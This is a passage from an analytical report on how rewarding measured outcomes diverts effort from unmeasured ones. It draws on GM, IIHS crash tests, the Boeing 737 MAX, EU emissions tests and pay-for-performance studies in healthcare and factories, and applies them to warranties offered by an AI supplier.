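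Injuries and deaths don't appear in the extract. If GM had included a single preventable death, valued at $1 million, the new switch would have been worth buying. In its recall presentation, published by the U.S. House of Representatives as *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), GM estimated a cost of $41.3 million for 778,563 vehicles. This was about $53 per vehicle, or 31 times the cost of fitting the better switch from the start. GM also forfeited $900 million to the government in 2015.

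In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2015), the record of an April 2014 hearing, Representative Diana DeGette cited a GM document that put the unacceptable cost increase at 57 cents, which is still almost four times the largest warranty saving in the email. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), an analysis of 619 pages of GM documents, links the 90 cents and the $400,000 to the switch that DeGiorgio approved in 2006. If that is right, GM went ahead with the change within about seven months of an email showing that it would lose money.

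### Did GM knowingly trade lives for pennies?

Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that GM's staff concentrated on cost because they didn't understand that they were dealing with a safety defect. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that turning the key to "Accessory" would disable the airbags. Valukas therefore didn't conclude, as a reader of the email easily might, that GM let people die to save 90 cents a car. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, likewise said that the Valukas report found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*.

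MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM's engineers classed the stalls as a "customer satisfaction" problem because they believed that people could still steer a stalled car. On this account, they misclassified the problem before anyone weighed the cost of fixing it. A company can reasonably ask whether fixing an annoyance would pay for itself, but it has no such choice about a safety defect. American law required GM to report such a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of identifying it.

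Valukas was not neutral, however. GM commissioned his investigation, and prosecutors later addressed their agreement with GM to him and two other lawyers. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence. It pointed out that in May 2004, six months before the first Cobalt inquiry, a GM committee had approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall. In a 1970s case against GM, a federal court had also ruled that a fault that stopped the engine created obvious safety hazards.

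The facts that GM admitted to prosecutors support parts of both accounts. The people who reviewed the switch in the summer of 2005 seem not to have understood the danger to the airbags, but some GM employees had known since 2001 that cutting the power would disable them. A senior manager also kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault, accepting that a loss of power steering was a safety defect in itself. The faulty switch caused the same loss and others, yet GM waited almost four more years to recall the cars that had it.

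The engineers probably didn't know in 2005 that they were weighing cost against working airbags. They did know that cars were stalling in traffic, and one of their own managers had told them it could be dangerous. Cost may also have influenced how they classified the fault, since calling it a safety defect would have led to an expensive recall. No document shows anyone choosing the label for that reason, but the word missing from the bulletin shows that at least one manager was thinking of the regulator when describing the fault.

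### A warning in the warranty records

GM had evidence of the fault in its own warranty claims. In 2014, Democratic staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee searched about 150,000 claims records for the recalled models. They found 133 reports of cars shutting off when they hit a bump or something knocked the key (*GM Warranty Claims for Ignition Switch Defects on Recalled Vehicles*, 2014). That is about one record in 1,100, and the staff thought their simple text search had probably missed some.

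The earliest report, from June 2003, concerned an Ion with only 3,474 miles on it, and the technician reproduced the fault. Another technician identified a weak spring in the switch as the cause. GM had 15 such reports by the end of 2004, before it closed its first inquiry.

Those early reports were all about the Ion. The first one about a Cobalt was in March 2007, so engineers who checked only the Cobalt's claims in 2005 might have found nothing, even though both cars had the same switch. GM did know by then of other complaints about the Cobalt, including those that led it to buy cars back. According to Fortune (2014), Valukas also found evidence that DeGiorgio had received warranty data, although DeGiorgio told other engineers there had been no complaints.

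Warranty claims about airbags were a separate warning. In 2007 the head of NHTSA's defects assessment division proposed an investigation after noticing that airbags in the Cobalt failed to inflate more often than those in similar cars. An internal presentation noted a spike in warranty claims and listed 29 crashes, with 25 injuries and four deaths. Airbag claims for the Cobalt and Ion were four times those for similar cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Dealers Still Waiting For Replacements, DeGiorgio Linked To Original Design And Upgrade* (2014). An agency review panel rejected the proposal because the problem "did not stand out".

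The stalling claims and the airbag claims had the same cause, but each set looked minor on its own. Investigators outside GM connected the two early in 2007, after two teenagers had died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin. A police officer and then a team at Indiana University concluded that the key had been in the "Accessory" position, which had stopped the airbags from inflating. GM's own investigators did not identify the switch as the probable cause until 2012.

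A company that ranks faults by what it spends on repairs can easily miss a hazard like GM's faulty ignition switch. A fault that led to 133 dealer visits over nine years would rank near the bottom, particularly when the remedy was to take some keys off a ring, and far below a rattling door that annoyed thousands of owners. GM also made the pattern harder to see by leaving the word "stall" out of its service bulletin. A dealer who searched for that word after a customer complained of stalling would not have found the bulletin.

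Warranty data also becomes less useful as cars get older. The staff found 68 reports from 2007 and 2008 but only 20 from the following four years. Cars with the faulty switch were still on the road, so the drop probably reflects expiring warranties more than a safer fleet. The regulator could not easily fill the gap, because manufacturers had to give it only broad summaries of their warranty data unless it asked for individual claims.

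An AI supplier with an accuracy warranty could create a similar record and overlook it in the same way. The energy company's April sample stayed within the error limit, so the supplier owed nothing and could have filed the results without noticing the advice about relighting a boiler. Sampling under the warranty would then have recorded a serious hazard that nobody acted on. The record helps only if someone sorts the errors by how dangerous they are instead of by what they cost.

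### Did the warranty divert effort?

Without a warranty, the better switch would have cost GM the same $850,000 and saved it nothing on claims. The warranty therefore gave GM a reason to fix the hazard, but a weak one, worth at most 15 cents against a cost of $1.70.

According to the admitted facts, GM's engineers spent time on the switch, considered several fixes and rejected them. They neglected a known problem, but the facts don't show that they did so to work on faults with larger warranty bills, as they would have if the warranty had caused diversion. Nothing in the record suggests that they would have treated the switch better without a warranty.

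The misclassification did more damage than the warranty figure, because it allowed GM to treat cost as the deciding question. The figure may also have done harm by drawing discussion towards what GM could count, since someone there could estimate the saving on claims to the nearest five cents while nobody had an estimate of the injuries. But GM was judging the switch by cost anyway. It had rejected fixes for lack of a "business case" in March 2005, six months before the probable date of the email.

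Despite the warranty calculation, DeGiorgio approved the stronger switch in 2006 after numerous complaints from colleagues. In terms of the multitask model, GM had some reason besides the warranty to act on the hazard, but not enough to make it repair the cars it had already sold. Product liability law should have strengthened that reason, since injured people could sue regardless of what the warranty covered.

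One case can't show how warranties affect manufacturers in general. A better test would follow a company that extends the warranty on its engines and gearboxes but not on the rest of the car. If the longer warranty diverts effort from uncovered parts, dangerous faults in those parts should take longer to fix than at similar companies that did not change their warranties. Crash tests come closer to this kind of experiment, because the testers sometimes add a new test on a known date and manufacturers then redesign their cars to pass it.

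## What happened when car tests and an aircraft contract singled out one outcome?

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, started a crash test that struck only the driver's side of a car. Manufacturers changed dozens of models to do well in it. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of some models that had passed. The results let us compare how cars handled a hazard the test covered with how they handled nearly the same hazard on the untested side.

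### The untested side of the car

Since 1995 IIHS had run a *moderate overlap* test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 almost every car did well in it, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only the front corner of the car. The new *small overlap* test imitates such a crash, like one with a tree or utility pole. The car travels at 40 miles an hour and only 25% of its width hits the barrier, which misses most of the structure that would normally absorb the impact. At first about 10% of cars earned a good rating and 40% a poor one.

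According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by June 2016, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Manufacturers most often strengthened the compartment around the occupants, sometimes with only a few extra millimetres of metal.

IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. The table gives the rating each would have earned for that side. *Intrusion* is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

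| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
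| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

The RAV4's door opened, which in a real crash could let a passenger fall out. With the bumper covers off, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different from one side to the other. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

Some of the differences have innocent explanations. Cars are never quite symmetrical, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. IIHS thought the small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The Encore lost its good rating because the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags. The other four of the seven cars had a clearly weaker structure on the side IIHS hadn't been testing.

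IIHS also crashed a CR-V and a RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older, moderate overlap test, and both did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, wasn't surprised, because countries that drive on the left run that test on the American passenger's side, so a model sold worldwide has to do well on both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and nobody had been running it on the passenger's side, where the RAV4 did badly. Two cars are a small sample, and the moderate overlap crash is less demanding, but the RAV4's results would be hard to explain unless the tests had influenced its design.

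### Did passengers lose protection?

These results show that manufacturers worked selectively, but not that the test diverted effort from the passenger's side. IIHS compared the two sides of the same car, rather than comparing the passenger's side with what it would have been without the test.

Suppose a car had 18 inches of intrusion on each side before the test, and its maker then cut the driver's side to 5 inches and left the passenger's side alone. The gap is 13 inches, as in the RAV4, but the passenger has lost nothing. If the maker would have improved both sides to 12 inches without the test, the passenger has lost 6 inches of protection, which is diversion. Or the passenger's side might have started at 20 inches and fallen to 18 because the two sides share some parts, which is spillover. In all three cases, a crash in 2016 would show 5 inches of intrusion on the driver's side and 18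 on the passenger's.

The first round of tests makes large-scale diversion seem unlikely. Nine cars in ten couldn't earn a good rating even on the driver's side, so their makers had probably done little about this kind of crash and had little passenger-side work to give up. Passengers in cars like the Tucson may well have gained, if its maker strengthened both sides to pass the driver-side test. IIHS didn't measure whether the redesigns took engineers away from other safety work, such as side-impact protection, so that remains possible.

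IIHS also bears some responsibility for the imbalance. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the institute had encouraged automakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. This was reasonable, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. But the passenger side mattered too, since more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

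When IIHS published the 2016 results, it announced that it might start rating the passenger's side. It began doing so in October 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award. In IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), Mueller concluded that some manufacturers had clearly been "paying attention" to the earlier announcement. None of the 13 cars was rated poor or marginal for structure, though they were newer than the SUVs and of a different type, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The Mazda 6 earned a good passenger-side rating with 9 inches of intrusion at the door hinge, compared with 5 inches on the driver's side, so a manufacturer that wants only the rating has no reason to close the remaining gap.

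By 2023 almost every car that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) also compares driver deaths per police-recorded frontal crash from 2012 to 2020 by driver-side rating. After adjusting for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics, researchers found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for an acceptable rating and 5% for a marginal one.

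The crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the benefit in those crashes is probably larger than 12%. But good-rated cars may have had other safety features that the researchers didn't adjust for. The study covered only drivers. If its estimate is roughly right, the test could have left people better off overall even if passengers lost a little.

### A million dollars an aircraft

In 2011 Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX, a version of its 737 NG airliner with larger, more efficient engines, because Airbus was about to sell a more efficient rival. The fullest account of the MAX's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

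In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably "due to any reason". Boeing would also pay Southwest's training costs beyond the tenth hour if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides how much training pilots need, demanded simulator sessions or more than ten hours of training. The committee put Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million, which appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had an option to buy but hadn't ordered.

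Boeing could avoid these payments by making the MAX fly like the NG, which might also help pilots who switched between the two on the same day. It could also avoid them by persuading the FAA that the differences didn't matter. Boeing set a goal of no more than 16 hours of "Level B" training, which pilots can complete through lectures or a computer course, without a simulator.

The new engines made that harder. They sat higher and further forward than the old ones, and in some steep manoeuvres they could push the nose up and risk a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS used one sensor at a time, although each aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight and then an Ethiopian Airlines flight,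 until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What the training goal changed

Boeing's internal records link the training goal to how the company described MCAS. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, warned colleagues that a change connected with MCAS might put the goal at risk. A few weeks later, employees noted that presenting MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS inside the company and describe the system to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an older system. A Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed.

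On the morning of 30 March 2016, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a more powerful version of MCAS. It could act at lower speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees for the original. About three hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Forkner knew about it.

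The goal also counted against *synthetic airspeed*, a safety feature on Boeing's 787 that could estimate the plane's speed from other data if its normal speed sensors failed. In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize" the instruction to keep training at Level B. An engineer later complained that managers had rejected the feature three times because of its cost and its effect on training. The committee thought the feature might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed.

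Boeing's case comes closer to diversion than GM's handling of its ignition switch. Boeing's promise gave it a reason not to add a safety feature, while GM had a weak reason under its warranty to fix the hazard. In the multitask model, *k* was positive here because the feature itself made a payment more likely. Boeing would have had the same reason to refuse the feature even with twice as many engineers.

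### How much was due to the contract?

Teal and Leverkuhn told the committee that they had taken no part in the Southwest negotiations and were largely unaware of the contract. Engineers can still respond to a clause they have never read if managers turn it into a design goal. But Boeing had reasons to want Level B that were unrelated to Southwest. It was promising all its customers that the MAX would need no simulator training, which airlines would have struggled to provide quickly. Even in January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots. An FAA manager noted in 2015 that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training to save their customers money.

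Boeing would therefore probably have pursued the same goal without the clause. The clause made failure more expensive, but the committee cites no decision that an engineer or manager made because of the $1 million. Forkner wrote in 2014 that the blame for losing Level B would fall "squarely on my shoulders". His comment shows how strongly Boeing cared about the goal, but not how much of that concern came from one contract.

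The clause explains even less about the most dangerous parts of MCAS. Boeing made the software more powerful after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. The committee blames faulty assumptions for the software's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012 and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had also built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, with at least two sensors and less power over the tail.

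Pressure to deliver on time and weak regulation also contributed. Managers put up clocks that counted down to the MAX's milestones. By November 2016 the FAA had handed 79 of its 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and described the system as new. In its report, the committee accepts that Boeing sometimes did so, but criticises how Boeing explained the system.

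Simulator training in 2016 also might not have prepared pilots for MCAS. In 2015, FAA staff listed six systems that might require more training, and MCAS wasn't among them. Even if Boeing had lost its Level B rating and paid Southwest, the simulator sessions might not have covered MCAS.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without Republican staff, as CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* notes, and its judgements are severe. But the emails it quotes are strong evidence that Boeing withheld information from pilots to avoid simulator training, and that this goal helped to keep a safety feature off the aircraft. They are much weaker evidence that the Southwest clause caused either decision. In January 2020 Boeing dropped the goal and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

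### Emissions in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union has set limits on carbon dioxide from new cars since 2009. Each manufacturer must keep the average emissions of its new cars below a target, and regulators measure those emissions in a laboratory. A manufacturer can therefore comply by reducing fuel use in the test, even if its cars burn no less fuel on the road.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares official CO2 figures with data from real driving, taken from fuel use that drivers in Germany record on the website Spritmonitor and from the fuel monitors that new cars with combustion engines have had to carry since 2021. A gap of 37% means that a car with an official figure of 100 grams per kilometre emits about 137 on the road.

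| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road figures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' records | 4% |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' records | About 37% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' records | About 8% |
| 2021 to 2023 | New | Drivers' records | About 11% to 12% |
| 2021 | New | Fuel monitors | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Fuel monitors | 19% |

These figures leave out plug-in hybrids. Estimates also vary with the method. ICCT (2024), an earlier study from Díaz and colleagues' organization, the International Council on Clean Transportation, put the gap at 14.1% for 2022. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, estimated that the gap under the old test rose from 9% in 2000 to 42% in 2017. All of these estimates show the gap growing while the old test was in force.

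A growing gap between official and road emissions can cancel most of an apparent improvement. Suppose a maker's average official figure falls from 160 to 120 grams, a cut of 25%. If road emissions go from 4% above the official figure to 37% above it over the same period, they fall only from about 166 grams to 164.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, found that manufacturers increasingly gamed the measure. According to the Cato Institute's summary, published under the same title, about 65% of the improvement in laboratory tests since the policy began was false. As in the problem Baker described, the measure stopped tracking what the payer wanted. The rule was meant to lower emissions on the road, so the uncovered harm wasn't a separate task, as it was with the neglected side of the RAV4.

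Transport & Environment's own figures have road emissions falling by 10% from 2000 and laboratory emissions falling by 31%, so they don't show that the rule made cars dirtier. Road emissions might have fallen by less without it. The rule may have diverted engineers to the test who would otherwise have improved fuel use on the road, but the measured gap can't show what they would have done.

### What a new test changed

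Europe began replacing the old test in September 2017. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that researchers expected the new test to halve the gap, and that one of them warned that new loopholes could let it grow again. The gap fell from about 37% to about 8%, more than they had expected, and then began to rise.

Changing the test made the official figures more accurate without necessarily making cars cleaner. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, while road emissions fell by 15%. Electric cars account for nearly all of the drop in road emissions. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and road emissions by 1%.

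Plug-in hybrids, which run on both a battery and an engine, explain much of that difference. In 2021 their road emissions were 265% above the official figure, and by 2023 they were 401% above it, or about five times as high, mainly because the test assumes people drive on the battery far more than they do. A manufacturer can therefore lower its official average without manipulating the laboratory test, by selling more plug-in hybrids, whether or not their owners charge them. In newer data from Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, these cars emitted only 14% less on the road than ordinary combustion cars.

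The European Union corrected the assumption in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. Peter Mock, who heads ICCT in Europe, said that even the 2025 version doesn't estimate road emissions accurately, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). A draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections.

In most of Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained on balance from gaming, even when the official figures fooled them. Gaming costs manufacturers less than real improvement, and buyers got enough of the saving through lower prices to outweigh the harm of being misled about fuel use. The lower prices did not compensate people harmed by the extra carbon dioxide.

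### A rating, a contract and a rule

Only the Boeing case involves a contract. The crash test produces a rating, which can win a manufacturer customers and an award but doesn't require it to pay anyone. The emissions limits are law. Ratings and laws may put more pressure on engineers than one customer's guarantee would, because they apply to every maker in a market and buyers can compare the results. Boeing also stood to pay far more than AI suppliers typically owe in uptime credits.

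Who writes the measure also matters. IIHS wanted fewer deaths and could add the passenger's side to its test without asking carmakers. Southwest would save money if its pilots trained less, so it had little reason to ask Boeing for a different promise.

The crash tests are the best reason to expect AI suppliers to work selectively, because some manufacturers treated two sides of the same car differently. If the energy company's checkers sampled only English conversations, the supplier could correct the English answers about tariffs and leave mistakes in the Polish ones. Improvements may be more likely to spill over than they were with the RAV4. Extra metal on the left of a car does nothing for the right, but correcting a shared price list would help customers in both languages, though correcting only the English instructions would not.

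The emissions gap is most relevant to accuracy guarantees. A supplier that chooses which questions to test could raise its score by choosing easier ones, without giving customers better answers. Boeing's experience applies where preventing an uncovered harm makes a covered failure more likely. If the supplier owes credits whenever the agent fails to answer, it has a reason to resist a safeguard that stops the agent from answering dangerous questions.

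None of the three cases has a comparison group that would let a researcher measure diversion. Every carmaker in the market faced the same crash test or emissions limit, and nobody can observe how Boeing would have developed the MAX without its promise to Southwest.

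## How much does unrewarded work suffer where researchers have measured it?

In April 2004, Britain's National Health Service began paying family doctors' practices for meeting targets on listed tasks. A practice earned money for checking the blood pressure of patients with diabetes, but not for checking the cholesterol of patients with peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). Practices recorded both kinds of work on their computers, so researchers could track the unpaid work too.

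### Paid and unpaid care in British clinics

The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, tied up to 25% of a family doctor's income to its targets. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) tracked 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. They projected each activity's trend from the three years to March 2003 to estimate what would have happened without the scheme, then compared that estimate with what the practices did once the payments began.

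In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose above their trends. The biggest jumps were in recording whether patients smoked, and some of that rise may have been doctors writing down answers they had previously left out of the notes. Unpaid activities stayed close to trend. By the third year, unpaid tests and measurements were 5.6 percentage points below trend overall. Unpaid prescribing was also below trend, though results varied a lot between activities.

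Care can improve and still fall below trend. In the year to March 2003, 30.7% of patients with peripheral arterial disease had a recent cholesterol result on file. Four years later 53.7% did, but 63.8% would have if the trend had continued. If it would have continued without the scheme, then the scheme caused about ten patients in every hundred to miss a test.

The projected trend may not be a good guide. Among patients with coronary heart disease, the share with a blood sugar result rose from 27.5% to 52.6% in two years. The projection put it at 95.5% by the scheme's third year, but it reached 85.9%. Progress that fast would probably have slowed anyway as clinics ran out of patients who were easy to test. Six of the paid activities also finished significantly below their trends, which a lack of payment can't explain. The timing also counts against the idea that clinics diverted effort from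 unpaid work to paid work, because unpaid work held up in the first year, when paid work was rising fastest, and slipped after paid work had levelled off.

Even so, unpaid activities did worse relative to their trends than paid ones. When Doran and colleagues used the first two years of data to predict the third, which came before payments began, the prediction errors were small. They suggest that practices may have concentrated on patients who earned them money, and that on-screen prompts about paid tasks during appointments may have added to this. But the scheme began everywhere at once, so they had no practices outside it for comparison. Their study is fair but not conclusive evidence that a small amount of effort was diverted from unpaid work.

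Later research has added little on unpaid work. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, but all their figures for activities that were never paid come from Doran and colleagues. The median unpaid activity was exactly on trend after one year and 1.9 points below it after three, with the middle half between 5.5 points below and 0.1 above. The median paid activity was 6.1 points above trend after one year but only 0.7 above after three. By then the payments seem to have bought little extra paid work, so even a small loss in unpaid work matters when judging the scheme.

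The review also reports that some studies found that paying clinics to record health risks or give smoking advice for one group of patients improved the same work for other patients, for whom the clinics were not paid. But patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, and many clinic staff thought the targets took attention from patients' own concerns.

These findings don't show that patients were worse off overall. By the third year, hospital admissions that the paid care might have prevented had fallen by 7.7% compared with admissions unrelated to the scheme, although other health programmes were running at the same time. Deaths from the targeted conditions didn't fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

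### A reminder system that could have served both

Research on bonuses in California used a comparison group, which the British studies of unrewarded care lacked. In 2002 the health insurer PacifiCare announced bonuses for Californian medical groups that did well on five clinical measures. A group with an average number of PacifiCare's Medicare patients could earn about $30,000 a year. In 2003 PacifiCare and five other insurers started a joint scheme with bonuses roughly ten times as large. *Can you get what you pay for?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2010) compared the Californian groups with groups in Washington and Oregon, which reported the same measures to PacifiCare but could earn no bonus.

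PacifiCare's bonuses had no clear effect on the work they rewarded. Under the joint scheme, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 points in the first year and 6 in the second, relative to the north-western groups. Breast cancer screening barely changed.

Insurers did not pay for performance on chlamydia screening until 2004. The screening rate fell by 2.5 points relative to the Northwest under PacifiCare's scheme and by 5.3 points in the first year of the joint scheme. After the insurers began paying for it, the gap shrank to 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

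Mullen and colleagues had expected chlamydia screening to rise because, like cervical screening, it depends on finding the right patients and getting them to book a visit, and many of the patients are the same women. A computer system that sends reminders for one test could send them for the other. They suggest that adding chlamydia to such a system still cost something, and nobody was paying for it. Shared tools therefore make spillover easier but don't guarantee it. Similarly, reviewers who check the energy company's agent for factual errors may let cruel replies through unless someone asks them to flag those too.

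Work that earns a little can also suffer when other work earns more. PacifiCare paid for prescribing preferred antibiotics, but the other insurers didn't, so this measure was worth about a tenth as much as the ones they all rewarded. The rate of preferred prescribing fell by 2.8 points and then by 3.4. A contract with large credits for outages and small ones for wrong answers could reduce accuracy in the same way, even though it covers accuracy.

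The chlamydia result warrants some caution. The first drop came while the bonuses were too weak to raise paid work measurably, which is odd if paid work caused the drop. Groups may already have been preparing for the joint scheme, which the insurers had announced a year ahead, or something else may have changed in California. Mullen and colleagues also examined more than a dozen measures, a few of which would probably move by chance. Most of the other unpaid measures showed no convincing change, and the researchers concluded that the bonuses caused neither a major improvement nor a notable disruption in care.

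### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Doctors and medical groups know that someone may read their records. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied what happens to quality when workers have good reason to think that nobody will check it. They ran an experiment with 126 workers who did simple jobs, such as packing, at five factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each person's output but inspected no more than 5% of the goods, and they didn't trace faults to individuals.

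For about a day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. For another day, the same worker received only a letter of encouragement. The researchers chose at random who got the bonus first. They also hired inspectors to secretly check every item.

The bonus came to about 40% of base pay, and it raised output by 16.2% compared with the letter. The average defect rate rose by a third, from 1.2% to 1.6%, with a p-value of 0.06. A regression on the logarithm of the defect rate puts the rise at 72.4%, but this overstates it, because an hour that goes from no defects to one counts as an enormous increase, and about a quarter of all hours had none. Hong and colleagues report that using the plain rate gives qualitatively the same result.

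The factories still produced more good units. For example, a worker who packed 100 clocks an hour, with 1.2 defects on average, would pack 116 under the bonus, with between 1.9 and 2.4 defects, depending on which estimate is right. That trade might suit a clockmaker but not someone who buys an alarm to protect a house.

The effect also differed greatly depending on how workers were normally paid. Those who normally earned a fixed hourly wage raised their output by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers normally paid per item (a piece rate) raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The published version of the study, Hong and colleagues (2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only among workers on fixed wages.

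### Nursing homes and their published scores

American nursing homes faced a weaker but more public incentive when the government made them disclose scores for only some aspects of care. A good score earned no payment, but it could attract residents. Lu (2012) found in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes cut spending on quality, which suggests that they moved existing effort from the unpublished aspects of care to the published ones.

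In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that non-profit nursing homes responded as strongly as commercial ones, improving on disclosed measures and getting worse on less disclosed ones. This fits the multitask model's prediction that conscience alone doesn't stop effort from shifting to rewarded work.

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) studied the same policy in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* and reached a more positive conclusion, finding that reported and unreported care both improved overall. Unreported care improved most in homes that scored well or were improving, while in low-scoring homes it stayed the same or got worse. Perhaps the better homes improved their management in ways that helped all their residents, while the weaker ones could raise a published score only by taking staff time from something else. This is a guess, but it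 would explain some of the disagreement.

Both findings depend heavily on the homes' own reports. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023) cites earlier findings of substantial under-reporting nationally on at least some indicators. If homes learned to record fewer problems on the published measures, the published scores would improve without better care, and the gap between published and unpublished work would look wider than it was.

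### When losses are larger

| Setting | Reward | Could others see the unrewarded work? | Change in rewarded work | Change in unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British practices | Up to 25% of doctors' income | Partly, in patients' records | Up sharply in year one, little above trend by year three | On trend in year one, tests 5.6 points below in year three |
| Californian medical groups | Bonuses, small and then larger | Yes, in PacifiCare's reports | Cervical screening up 3.5 to 6 points, other results mostly unclear | Chlamydia screening down 2.5 to 5.3 points, other results mostly unclear |
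| Factory workers on hourly wages | About 40% of base pay | Hardly at all | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% |
| Factory workers on piece rates | About 40% of base pay | Hardly at all | Output up 3.7% | No significant change |
| Nursing homes (Lu) | More residents | Not in the published scores | Improved | Deteriorated |
| Nursing homes (Werner and colleagues) | More residents | Not in the published scores | Improved | Improved overall, but not in low-scoring homes |

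**Strength of the reward.** The size of a payment matters less than how much it changes behaviour. The two groups of factory workers had similar bonuses, but the piece-rate workers already had a reason to work fast and were probably near their limit. An AI supplier that already loses customers after every outage may be in a similar position, so promising credits might change its work very little.

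Evidence is mixed on whether unrewarded work benefits from sharing inputs with rewarded work. Clinics paid to record risks in one group of patients also recorded them for others, which was the same task on the same form. Chlamydia screening, which is a different test from cervical screening, fell despite the overlap between them. Spillover looks most likely when the rewarded and unrewarded work are nearly identical.

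A letter of encouragement raised the factory workers' output by about 9% over their ordinary level. Defects did not measurably rise after adjustment for differences between workers, so they had been able to do more without sacrificing quality. Yet when the same people could earn a bonus, those on hourly wages let quality drop. A supplier with spare capacity can therefore protect unrewarded work, but may still neglect it.

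Some of the best evidence that visibility matters comes from earlier experiments that Hong and colleagues describe. Hossain and List (2012) offered output bonuses in one of the same factories, for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no loss of quality. Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) paid academics to review journal articles on time. The reviews came faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew who the reviewers were, were no worse. The reports to the articles' authors, who didn't know who the reviewers were, became slightly shorter.

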